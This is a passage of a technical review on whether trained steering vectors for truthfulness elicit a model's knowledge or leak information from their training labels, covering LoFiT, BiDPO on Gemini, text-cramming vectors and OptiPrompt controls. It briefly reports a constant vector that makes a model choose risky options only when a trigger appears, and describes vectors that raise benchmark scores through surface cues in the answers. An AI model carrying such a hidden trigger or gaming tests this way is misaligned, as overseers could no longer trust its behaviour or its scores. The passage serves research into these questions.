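Yin and colleagues also trained LoFiT on TruthfulQA with the chat version of Llama 2 7B and tested the result on three other benchmarks. MC1 accuracy rose from 33.7% to 54.5%. Accuracy changed from 76.5% to 76.7% on TriviaQA, from 62.9% to 64.4% on Natural Questions and from 40.3% to 40.5% on MMLU. (ITI lowered all three scores by between two and four points, although Li and colleagues had seen gains on the original LLaMA.)

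So the vector didn't make the model more accurate about facts in general. Distributional leakage would produce this pattern, because the wrong options in the TriviaQA and Natural Questions tests are often another name, and a preference for denials or careful phrasing would do little to help the model pick the right one.

The vector would produce the same pattern if it strengthened a narrow feature the model already had. For example, the model could track whether a claim is a popular myth. Strengthening that feature would help on questions about misconceptions but not on a question about who won a particular tournament. The result counts against a broad truth feature that improves factual answers everywhere, but it doesn't distinguish between leakage and a narrow feature.

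The size of the TruthfulQA gain doesn't help decide the question either. On MQuAKE, the researchers put a false premise before each question ("Imagine that...") and counted an answer as correct if it followed from the premise. LoFiT raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 18.9% to 73.4% with 134 training examples. Many of those answers are false in the real world, so a truth direction can't explain the gain. Offsets of this size can evidently change how a model approaches a whole type of question.

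### Which words a vector favours

The simplest form of distributional leakage is an output bias, meaning that the vector makes certain words more likely whatever the question is. A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying the same step to a steering direction d shows which tokens the direction favours. If C stands for this step (including the normalisation before it) and h for the activations, then approximately

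C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

The second term is the same for every question.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether this term predicts the effect of steering, using directions computed from averages and tasks with one-token answers, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia. The score that C(d) gives to the target token correlated with how much steering raised that token's probability (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 on three models). The effect of steering correlated even more strongly with how often the unembedding, applied to a layer's activations, already picks out the right answer (0.86 to 0.91 on five models).

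By comparison, probe accuracy was a poor predictor of whether steering would work. In one of the models, probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. This may be why ITI worked badly when it used probe weights as the steering direction.

In a demonstration, Billa computed a vector from prompts whose answer is Paris and prompts whose answer is London, and added it while Gemma 2 2B completed the London prompts. The model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Adding the vector had no effect at the middle layer, where applying the unembedding did not yet recover the answers. A constant vector can thus supply a specific answer through the output step, whether that answer is true or false.

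A truth vector can carry much less this way. Correct answers to different questions rarely share a name or a number, but they do share words such as "no", "not" and "actually". If a truth vector works mainly by favouring tokens, it adds what the labelled answers have in common. Billa didn't test truthfulness or trained vectors, so finding out whether LoFiT works this way requires examining LoFiT's own offsets.

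Yin and colleagues projected their offsets onto the vocabulary and found such words among the top tokens for some of them. The top tokens include "actual" and "Actually" for one head, "except" and "rarely" for another, and "particular" and "sufficiently" for a third. The third head is in the last layer, so its offset reaches the output almost unchanged. The other two are near the middle of the network, so later layers can still transform what they add. These are selected examples, and their top tokens also include many meaningless fragments.

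The clearest case comes from a different task, CLUTRR, which asks how two characters in a short story are related. Training raised accuracy from 64.7% to 89.7%, and several offsets then favoured words like "cousin", "father" and "uncle". These words are the possible answers, so the offsets contain information about the answer set as a whole. The offsets also favoured "founder" and the beginning of "ancestor", which the researchers say do not explicitly appear in the training data. The labels must have led the optimiser to a family concept that the model already had.

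By a rough calculation, a steering vector that only favoured answers opening with a negation could raise Llama 2 7B's MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA by about nine points, about a third of LoFiT's gain. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Suppose that these rates hold for MC1 questions with one true and four false answers, and that the openings are independent. Then only the true answer opens with a negation on about 20% of questions, and only false answers do on about 16%. Starting from 28.4% accuracy, a vector that always ranked a negated answer first would gain 14 points on the first group and lose 5 on the second. Length and hedging could add to the net gain.

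*new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains that a model that sees all the options together can pick the odd one out, because several false options are often paraphrases of each other. LoFiT couldn't use this shortcut because Yin and colleagues used the original scoring, in which the model sees one answer at a time.

An output bias also can't explain some of the steered models' answers. Asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, the unsteered Llama 2 7B names George Lucas. With LoFiT, it names Richard Marquand and adds that he died in 1987, a correct detail that isn't in the reference answer. With RED, another fine-tuning method, it also mentions Marquand but denies that he directed the film. LoFiT also changes the 13B model's answers. The model correctly identifies the red liquid in a cooked steak as myoglobin instead of blood, and when asked for a city whose name begins with "New",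 it says New Brunswick instead of New York.

A vector that favoured the token "myoglobin" everywhere would ruin other answers, so the names almost certainly came from the model. The labels may have trained the vector to push the model away from the most famous answer, which is wrong unusually often in TruthfulQA. The corrections would then depend on both a pattern in the dataset and the model's real knowledge. But that push should also have hurt performance on TriviaQA, where the famous answer is more often right, and LoFiT's performance did not fall there. The researchers chose the handful of published examples, so it's hard to say how common such corrections are.

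A direct test would add the constant scores C(d) to the model's output and leave the activations unchanged. If this recovered most of the gain, the vector would be mainly an output bias. Yin and colleagues don't report such a test.

### BiDPO on Gemini

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Kurzeja worked with colleagues at Google DeepMind on a trained truth vector for Gemini 1.5, a much stronger model than Llama 2. They used two sizes, the smaller Flash and the larger Pro. Their method, BiDPO, trains one vector in one layer in both directions. Adding the vector should favour the true answer, and subtracting it should favour the false one. The loss averages −log σ(β m(v)) and −log σ(−β m(−v)). (In their tests, ordinary DPO worked about as well.)

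The vector was trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions and tested on others, with all the answer options visible to the model. On the first version of Flash, it raised accuracy by 16 points. Putting the same 256 questions in the prompt raised accuracy by about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%, and LoRA raised it by 17.8 points. Results on Pro were similarly positive.

Google then updated both models, and the vector's advantage over prompting disappeared. The vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but LoRA and prompting with 256 examples both now reached 95%. Pro started at about 83%, and examples in the prompt raised it above 95%. The team concluded that the first versions had been unusually bad at learning from examples in a prompt. Kurzeja and Turner called the overall result "largely negative".

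As with Li and colleagues' prompts, the high scores don't show that the updated models already knew the answers, because the examples contained the same labels as the vector's training data.

In the team's most informative result, one update on one question raised accuracy on the first version of Flash by 10.5 points, or about 27 of the 256 validation questions. Several other random seeds gave gains of 7 points. The question's label supplied at most one bit of information. The team also tuned the vector's sign, its size and the learning rate, but choosing the best of 100 runs would add fewer than seven bits. So the vector can hardly have contained the answers to 27 questions. The model must already have been able to tell the right options from the wrong ones, either by their truth or by their appearance.

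The same vector changed accuracy by −1.0 points on MMLU, −0.7 on Natural Questions and +0.6 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The team also trained vectors on labelled questions from each benchmark and tested them on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Scores stayed close to the baseline, even with 256 training examples. If labels could add general knowledge to a vector, or if a vector could easily help the model use knowledge it already had, MMLU scores should have improved as well. TruthfulQA is unusual both in its simple surface patterns and in its focus on misconceptions, and these results don't show which of the two explains the improvement there. On the updated models, the gain from one example was no longer statistically significant.

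A fixed preference for certain output tokens is a less likely explanation here than for LoFiT. If the model answers by naming an option and the options appear in random order, favouring one label does not improve accuracy, so the vector has to change how the model compares the options. But it could do so by strengthening a tendency to pick the odd one out or the most hedged answer, and TurnTrout had shown how well such rules can score with the question hidden. The team acknowledged that their vector might only have made the model look for simple patterns.

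The gains were small or absent when the model had no options to choose from. When the first version of Flash wrote free answers to TruthfulQA questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the steered answer better 56.6% of the time, slightly but significantly more than half. On the updated models, the vector made free answers slightly worse, which the team confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which one was steered. A vector that made the model more likely to state facts it has learned should help most when the model has to write the answer itself. A vector that improves multiple-choice answers but not free answers looks more like a test-taking strategy, though it is hard to rule out a feature that only helps the model recognise myths.

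The vectors transferred no better to other tests of factuality. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. The team saw accuracy on one part of it rise from 25% to 56%, which looked like strong evidence for a general truth feature. They later discovered that their copy of the data had the correct and incorrect answers swapped for every question. If each question had two possible answers, the vector had lowered accuracy from 75% to 44%. A drop that large would suggest that the cues that mark true answers in TruthfulQA tend to mark false ones in HaluEval. The team's summary was that the vectors preserved HaluEval performance at best.

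One result fits elicitation better. A version of the vector that the team selected for preserving general abilities also improved one measure of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion) by 5 points, and TruthfulQA's answer patterns would not obviously help with that. Other measures of sycophancy didn't change.

### A trained vector that only detects errors

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, trained a vector to detect false answers rather than prevent them. After the model finishes an answer, they run the question and answer through it again with this Truthfulness Separator Vector added in one layer. Training pushes true and false answers into separate clusters at the last layer, and a new answer is scored by which cluster it is closer to. Because the vector is added only after the answer is written, it can't correct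 a wrong one.

For TruthfulQA, the method used 32 labelled answers and then added 128 unlabelled ones, which it labelled itself. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector's AUROC (the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one) was 80.9% with the 32 labelled answers alone and 84.2% with the other 128 added. Labelling all the training data raised it only to 85.5%. Without the vector, the clusters scored about 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

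The model generated the answers in this experiment, so the writing style of TruthfulQA's own answers is a less likely explanation. The vector trained on TruthfulQA also worked on TriviaQA, where it reached 79.8%, compared with 84.0% for a vector trained on TriviaQA itself. Thirty-two labels can contain almost no information about thousands of trivia questions, so this is better evidence that the information was already in the model than LoFiT or the Gemini experiment provides.

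That information may be mostly about the model's confidence. On the same TriviaQA test, perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model, scored 76.3% without any labels or vector. The transferred vector scored only 3.5 points higher. A model can assign low probability to its answer without encoding a better one, so even accurate detection of wrong answers doesn't show that steering could have produced the correct ones.

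## Vectors that store text and facts outright

The gains from trained vectors on held-out questions don't show whether a vector can store answers at all. To store them, a vector needs enough capacity, and the frozen model must be able to turn its numbers back into the right words. Two groups of researchers have tested this by training vectors to store something the model did not know, long texts in one case and the meaning of a code name in the other.

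### Cramming a text into one vector

A language model converts each input token into a vector before the first layer processes it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one extra vector in front of each text and trained a separate vector for each, starting from random numbers and keeping the model frozen. At each training step, the model predicts every token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it, and gradient descent changes the vector to make the correct tokens more probable. The researchers stopped when the model predicted every token correctly or after 5,000 steps.

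A text counted as stored if the model correctly predicted more than 99% of its tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector of 4,096 numbers could store a book passage of 1,568 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words.

The model can predict a good part of a novel without any vector, so the length of the text overstates what the vector supplied. The researchers therefore subtracted the model's unaided performance in two ways. The token gain is the number of tokens predicted correctly with the vector minus the number predicted correctly without it. The information gain does the same with bits:

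C_H = H_LM − H_LM+mem.

H_LM is the text's total cross-entropy under the model alone, which is the sum of −log₂ p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. H_LM+mem is the same sum with the vector in place. A token with probability 1/8 adds three bits to the sum. If the vector raises that probability to nearly 1, the gain is almost three bits.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on old books, fan fiction published after the model's release, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

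| Text | Longest stored text (tokens) | Token gain | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The results for the books and the fan fiction are almost the same, although only the books could have been in the model's pretraining data. The random words are the most relevant to leakage. The model can predict some of their tokens, since the first half of a long word suggests the second, but its weights contain no information about which word comes next, so the roughly 4,500 bits must have come from the vector. All the truth labels in TruthfulQA together supply at most 5,918 bits, which means a single vector can hold a comparable amount of new information.

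The information gain hardly depends on the kind of text. Random words need more bits per token, so fewer of them fit in the vector. When a text needed more bits than the vector could supply, training still reduced the uncertainty by about the same number of bits.

The information gain is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that 4,096 numbers can hold at 16 bits each. Stored as a file, the vector takes up more space than the text it reproduces. The 98,000 bits for ITI's per-head shift is the same kind of upper limit, and the usable amount is probably much smaller there too.

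Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama 3.2 1B could store 512 tokens in one vector and 7,168 tokens in 16, or 448 per vector. The much smaller Pythia 160M stored 2,016 tokens in 32 vectors, close to the longest text it can process.

### The same result with a steering vector

A crammed vector, unlike a steering vector, sits in the input like an additional word, and later tokens can attend to it. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, had already stored text in steering vectors, using the smallest version of GPT-2. They trained one vector of 768 numbers per sentence and added it to the activations at every token. When they added it in the middle of the network, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens exactly, given only a beginning-of-sentence marker.

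On a scale where 100 means an exact copy, vectors added in the sixth or seventh of the 12 layers scored 100, while vectors added just before the output scored 6.7. A constant shift at the output favours the same tokens at every position, so it can't produce a sentence in which the words have to change. When the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with the tokens written so far and produce a different next word each time.

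Subramani and colleagues also tried placing the vector in the input, as in cramming. One input vector scored 81.7 on sentences from books, and even 50 of them didn't quite match a single vector added inside the model. A steering vector may therefore store text at least as well as an input vector, though GPT-2 is too small for us to conclude the same about Llama. The steering vectors reproduced random tokens less accurately than real sentences, so the model's knowledge of English supplied some of the content in the successful cases.

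### How the model reads a crammed vector

Accuracy for the 99% threshold is measured by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, even if it would have got them wrong itself. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model write freely from the vector and found that the remaining errors were almost always in the first or second token. After a wrong first word, the model continues a different text. On Llama 3.1 8B, runs with accuracy above 99% scored between 0.4% and 40% when the model wrote freely.

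They fixed this by training the vector on the first token alone until the model reproduced it. They then kept training the same vector, adding one token at a time, until the model could no longer reproduce the whole text. With vectors trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 1,438 tokens without error, so the high capacity was not an artefact of the threshold.

Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in chosen layers to find out how the model uses it. When they blocked attention to it in the earliest layers, the model could no longer reproduce the stored text. Blocking it in any one of the later layers where the vector receives between 20% and 60% of all attention made almost no difference. The model therefore takes in the text early, and the heavy attention later is mostly a side effect.

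The vectors also damaged the model's performance on other tasks. The researchers crammed the text of each multiple-choice question into a vector and put the vector in front of the original text. Although the model still had the full text, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal.

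A crammed vector thus makes the model recite a text without giving it the text in a usable form. Memorising answers requires more than recital, because a model with a stored answer key would have to look up the answer to whichever question it was asked, in any order, and still handle questions outside the key normally.

### Why the frozen model sets the limit

The vector stays the same throughout the text, and the model must derive more than a thousand different next tokens from it. The vector's stored content is whatever the frozen layers can extract by combining it with the preceding tokens. Two vectors that always have the same effect on the model therefore store the same thing, even if their numbers differ greatly.

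Tarasov and colleagues tested this by cutting models down to their first few layers, briefly fine-tuning them to repair the damage, and cramming again. Llama 3.1 8B stored 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. The vector had 4,096 numbers each time, so the difference came from the model.

Larger models also tend to store more. Qwen3 8B stored 774 tokens, and Qwen3 4B stored 512. The researchers describe capacity as rising steadily with depth and size, but their figures include exceptions. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, stored 455 tokens after being cut to eight layers, compared with 335 when whole. It also stored more than the larger SmolLM3 at every depth tested. The extra fine-tuning of the shortened models could explain the first exception. The second suggests that capacity depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size. Kuratov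 and colleagues' results also suggest this, since Pythia 2.8B stored only 128 tokens, while Llama 3.2 1B stored 512 in a vector with fewer numbers.

### City 12345

The second case involves much less stored information and a much more useful result. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues studied how a model can learn a fact that no training example states. They trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and compass directions between cities around the world and a real city identified only by a code name, such as "City 12345". They then asked the model for the city's real name and other facts about it.

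The researchers trained a single vector on these examples by gradient descent, starting from random numbers. They added it to the output of the multilayer perceptron in one layer, only at the tokens of the code name.

In principle, a few examples are enough to identify the city. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, and two more usually leave a single location. The model already encodes how far London is from Cairo or Toronto, so a vector that makes it process "City 12345" as it would "London" improves its predictions on all the training examples at once. Gradient descent can find such a vector, and the vector doesn't have to store each distance separately.

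On the held-out questions, the trained vectors did as well as LoRA fine-tuning or better. Success depended on the layer, and for Tokyo both methods generalised only when applied in layers 14 to 16. LoRA applied to every layer had far more trainable parameters but almost completely failed the held-out questions about cities. The researchers suggest that LoRA in a single layer does better because it avoids overfitting. A method with more capacity can fit the distances without connecting the code name to a city, while a smaller one has to rely more on what the model already knows.

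The team also compared the trained vectors with naive ones, each computed as the average activation for the real concept minus the activation for the code name. They report detailed comparisons for a related task, in which a six-letter code name stands for a numerical function such as "divide by four" and the training data are inputs and outputs. There the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the naive ones, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions, although the naive vectors also worked well when added in early layers. A trained vector was no closer to the naive vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Vectors trained for the same function from five different random starting points also had low similarity with one another.

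Crammed vectors for the same text are also often far apart, though Subramani and colleagues found that their sentence vectors clustered closely. A vector's direction is therefore a poor guide to what it stores. A trained truth vector that points away from the mass mean shift might contain memorised answers, or it might have the same effect on the model as the shift through a different mechanism.

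### Supplying a link and supplying the facts behind it

The city experiment involves both leakage and elicitation. The meaning of "City 12345" is leakage, since the researchers chose it and the model could not have known it. Suppose a steered model is then asked which river runs through City 12345, and it answers the Thames. That answer involves elicitation. The labels linked the code name to London, but the distances in the training data contain no information about rivers, so the model must have learned in pretraining that London is on the Thames.

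The link needs to carry only about 13 bits, enough to pick one city from 10,000 equally likely ones, but with it the model can answer any number of questions about London. Information has leaked even though the facts were already in the model, because without the link the model could only have guessed which facts applied.

Vectors also differ in how they supply a fact. Billa's Paris vector worked through the model's output step and made the model write "Paris" even where that was wrong. Wang and colleagues extracted a Tokyo vector from a LoRA adapter and applied the unembedding to it. The top tokens, which included "teger" and "engender", had no visible connection to the city. This vector apparently changes how later layers process the code name, so the model can get from the code name to the city's river, country or language.

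Truth labels might supply a link of this kind, for instance that questions in TruthfulQA's style should be answered as a fact-checker would answer them. But the city experiment has the advantage of testing facts that its training data could not have conveyed, whereas TruthfulQA's training and test questions follow the same patterns.

### From stored text to truth vectors

These experiments show that one vector can bring new information into a model, but they are not evidence that a vector fitted on truth labels does so. The researchers optimised each vector for a single text or link, whereas a truth vector has to work for every question. The city vector also affects only the tokens of its code name, so it can change what the model does with them without harming responses to other prompts.

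The same vector has to serve every question, but it can evidently carry a simple if-then rule. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to choose risky options when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe options otherwise. With a constant vector always added at the last token before the answer, the model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that the trigger, when present, affects the answer. Storing answers would take hundreds of such rules, one for each question, and none of these experiments tested that.

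Vectors trained by gradient descent, such as LoFiT's and the one for Gemini, are the most similar to the crammed ones. Their training sets had a few hundred questions, so the labels would fit easily into the thousands of bits that a crammed vector can hold. But crammed vectors lowered Llama's HellaSwag score by 21 points, while the Gemini vector barely changed Gemini's. This is some evidence that the Gemini vector didn't work by forcing stored content on the model, but it is weak because the models differ and a vector that stored only a few hundred bits might do much less damage.

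Averaged vectors such as ITI's are even less likely to store answers, because each label has so little influence on the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports similar stability elsewhere. For most datasets, the average over 150 contrasting pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average over the full set of 500.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether an averaged shift can carry a fact. Jumle gave two Qwen3.5 models a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper", recorded how it changed their activations in three late layers during a few follow-up messages, and averaged the change over the tokens of each message. In a later conversation on a related subject, he left out the sentence and added the stored shift instead. The models used the fact correctly in at most 15% of replies,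 compared with 96–98% when the sentence was in the prompt. When he doubled the shift's strength, the models mostly repeated "Pepper" in a loop. The shift also didn't help the models answer yes-or-no questions about the facts.

Jumle attributes this to averaging. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention retrieves the dog's name where a question requires it. A fixed average can keep only the part of the effect that is the same for every question, which for a name is little more than a tendency to say it. His other results fit this explanation. Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, affect most answers about food in the same way, and the stored shifts for these preferences did move replies in the right direction at moderate strength. The effect was much smaller than that of the sentence itself. It failed Jumle's preregistered test but passed when judges from other model families rated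 the replies.

Jumle's study covers only 12 facts and two models. He did not optimise the shifts, so his results provide little evidence about LoFiT. They do suggest that ITI's averaged vectors are much more likely to pick up a general habit from the labels, such as denying the premise, than the answer to any particular question.

The result also depended on which activations he subtracted. To store "I can't stand jazz music", he had to subtract the activations for the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan". When he instead subtracted the average for similar dislikes, such as rock or classical music, the shift kept the topic but lost the dislike, and the model recommended jazz. The mass mean shift contrasts true and false answers to the same questions, so it should likewise cancel most of the questions' subject matter.

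## Optimised prompts that learned from their training facts

Jumle's averaged shifts kept what many questions had in common and lost the fact specific to each one. In some datasets, the common part is enough to answer a good share of the questions. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how large that share can be. They fitted vectors to facts instead of truth labels and put them in the prompt, but the set-up is otherwise close to a trained truth vector's: the model is frozen, gradient descent adjusts a few thousand numbers, and the test answers are not in the training data. They also ran controls to measure how much the vectors learned from their training facts.

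### Filling in the blank

LAMA is a benchmark of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, place of birth, Florence). A template turns each fact into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in ..."), and the model is right if it gives "Florence" the highest probability. Zhong and colleagues used 34,039 facts from 41 relations in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Their main model was BERT, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides.

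LAMA has one handwritten template per relation. With these templates, BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Researchers treated this figure as a lower bound on how many facts the model stored, since better wording might bring out more. Two later methods used extra Wikidata facts to find better prompts. LPAQA chooses among mined and paraphrased wordings and reached 34.1%. AutoPrompt searches for five tokens, which usually make no sense together, and reached 42.2%.

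Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of words. It places m trainable vectors around the subject and the gap, each with 768 numbers like BERT's own word embeddings, and adjusts them to minimise

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, v_m),

where the sum runs over the subjects s and objects o in the relation's training set D. The researchers trained on 800 facts per relation and kept another 200 for development. None of these subject-object pairs appears in LAMA. Five vectors, or 3,840 numbers, raised accuracy to 47.6%. Starting from the embeddings of the hand-written template gave the best result, 48.6%.

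Taken at face value, BERT knows over half as many facts again as the hand-written templates had revealed.

### Guessing facts from other facts

Zhong and colleagues give the obvious reason to trust that conclusion, which is that learning where Dante was born shouldn't help you work out where John Donne was born. If the test answers really were independent of the training answers, nothing a prompt picked up from the training answers could have helped with the test answers.

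They checked this with two simple guessers that contain no language model. One always gives the relation's most common answer in the training data. It scores 17.3% on average, because a single answer dominates some relations. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the continent facts, and French is the answer to 60% of the native-language facts. Specifying one word in BERT's vocabulary takes about 15 bits, which is therefore enough information to score 72% on continents.

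The other guesser, a naive Bayes classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name, scores 24.6% on average. On "manufacturer" it reaches 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for always guessing the most common answer, because it learns that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. On "member of" it reaches 59.6%, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. It gets almost nothing right on capital cities, where the answers rarely repeat.

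So keeping the facts disjoint prevented answer memorisation from raising the score, but it left plenty of room for distributional leakage.

### Prompts for a model with no knowledge

The guessers show that the training facts contain usable patterns. Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for two damaged versions of BERT to find out whether a prompt can pick up these patterns too.

In the random-model control, every parameter of BERT has a random value. The network contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. AutoPrompt scored 0%. OptiPrompt scored about 17%, averaged over the relations, almost entirely by making the network give the most common answer every time.

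The random-embeddings control keeps BERT's trained layers but replaces its word embeddings with random ones. This also scrambles the output step, which uses the same embeddings. Each word still has a distinct embedding, but that embedding no longer carries information about the word's meaning. The control therefore isolates how well the trained layers help a prompt learn patterns without information about specific names. OptiPrompt's average was about 20%, only slightly higher than in the random model, but some relations changed a lot, with "member of" rising from 2.2% to 45.8%. The trained layers evidently make it easier for a prompt to connect words in the subject with particular answers.

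A truth vector might therefore absorb more from its labels in a capable model than in a random one, and a random-model control would then underestimate the leakage. AutoPrompt, for example, extracted nothing from the random model, but with the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, which asked what position a person held, made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone.

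This kind of leakage can occur without trained vectors or strange tokens. For the same relation, LPAQA changed the hand-written "has the position of" to "has the position of a". Adding "a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. They called a fact easy if naive Bayes got it right, or if either damaged BERT did after they fine-tuned all its parameters on the training facts. They called the rest hard. Subtracting the random model's 17% from OptiPrompt's 48.6% instead would not have isolated BERT's knowledge, because BERT may know many of the facts that the random model guesses correctly.

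| Prompt | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) | All facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

Easy facts make up 31% of the test but contribute nearly two thirds of OptiPrompt's gain over the hand-written templates. AutoPrompt gains only 2.4 points on hard facts, so most of its apparent recall could be guessing.

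The split doesn't cleanly separate leakage from recall. BERT gets 41.5% of the easy facts right with the hand-written templates, which contain no training facts, so some of the improvement on easy facts could also be recall. Zhong and colleagues also caution that they can't rule out ways of predicting the hard facts from the training data. For example, OptiPrompt correctly gives Oslo as the place where Francis Hagerup worked, but this may be because BERT has stored information about Hagerup or only because his name sounds Norwegian.

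Leakage can also lower the score on hard facts. When asked for Snowdon's continent, BERT answers Europe with LPAQA's prompt and Antarctica with OptiPrompt's. The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is net of such mistakes, so it may understate how much OptiPrompt helped BERT recall facts.

The part of the gain that comes from eliciting BERT's existing knowledge seems to depend heavily on how badly the original prompt was worded. The hand-written template for citizenship asks BERT to complete sentences such as "Jens Evensen is ... citizen" with the name of a country. An adjective fits better, so BERT answers "Danish" and scores 0.0% on the relation. LPAQA's "is a citizen of" raises the score to 41.5%, and OptiPrompt reaches 47.1% overall and 39.0% on the hard facts. OptiPrompt learned the form of the answer from the labels, but most of the countries came from BERT. For place of birth, where the hand-written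 template already reads naturally, OptiPrompt gets slightly fewer hard facts right than the template does (14.0% against 14.4%).

Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) write in their survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, that it is still unclear whether optimised prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

### The same controls for a truth vector

OptiPrompt fits separate vectors for each relation, and the answers within a relation often repeat. The true answers in TruthfulQA share phrasing more than names, but each of the controls could be adapted to test a truth vector for leakage.

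The published replications of ITI appear to lack a control with shuffled labels. If a vector fitted on shuffled labels still improved answers to held-out questions, the improvement could not depend on which answers were true. If the gain disappeared, it could have depended on either the truth of the answers or their phrasing.

The control comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and its interpretation is disputed even for probes. In their version, each word has the same random label wherever it occurs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task is unlike real language because the best model for it is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the underlying model is random, so the control doesn't measure the probe's capacity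 alone.

The closest published test on steering vectors is by Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed averaged vectors for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, from 800 pairs of contrasting answers, and swapped the labels in up to 40% of the pairs. If a fraction p of the pairs is swapped at random, the expected difference between the averages becomes

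(1 − 2p)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with correct labels. The vector keeps its direction and gets shorter. This is close to what Anderson and colleagues observed: the angle changed little and the length a lot, and steering suffered noticeably only beyond about 20%. They add that retuning the strength would make the method almost immune.

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, an averaged vector doesn't make a fifth of the answers wrong, as an answer key would. This is evidence against memorisation, though the experiment didn't involve steering for truth. With half the labels swapped, only noise remains. ITI would scale that noise up to full strength, and the result would resemble its random-direction control.

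The shuffled-label control would be more informative for LoFiT, because a trained vector could fit the shuffled labels of its own training questions. The control would then show how much a vector of that size can memorise.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more careful form of shuffling. Its probes predict which of a model's hidden states lead to success. Because some positions in the text succeed more often than others, a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on the shuffled ones, by 0.284 AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B.

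A researcher could shuffle the truth labels in TruthfulQA within groups of similarly styled answers, such as short answers that open with "No". A vector fitted to the shuffled labels would capture only the link between style and truth. If it worked as well as the real-label vector, style would be enough to explain the gain. If it did much worse, the real-label vector must use something beyond the matched styles.

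A researcher can test for leakage by training a truth vector on a randomly initialised network and measuring multiple-choice accuracy, since such a network can't write readable answers. Any gain on held-out questions would be leakage, because the network has no knowledge to elicit. A vector could plausibly produce such a gain by raising the probability of words like "no" at the output. Finding no gain would be weaker evidence against leakage because, as AutoPrompt illustrates, the same fitting procedure may exploit patterns only when it is applied to a trained model. No truth vector seems to have been tested this way.

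One control trains a classifier to pick true answers without seeing the questions. High accuracy would mean that the labels can be predicted from the answers alone, but it wouldn't prove that a vector fitted to those answers uses the same cues. Researchers have run this control several times on TruthfulQA, though apparently not alongside a truth vector.

### What TruthfulQA gives away

The benchmark's frequent denials were hard to avoid, given that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *TruthfulQA*, set out to test common misconceptions.

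The original multiple-choice version has another pattern. One question is whether water can be turned into wine. Only one option is supposed to be correct, but if "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "Yes, water can be turned into wine" would be too. A test-taker can therefore reject the Jesus option without knowing anything about chemistry or religion. TurnTrout's decision tree combines this kind of elimination with choosing the option least like the others.

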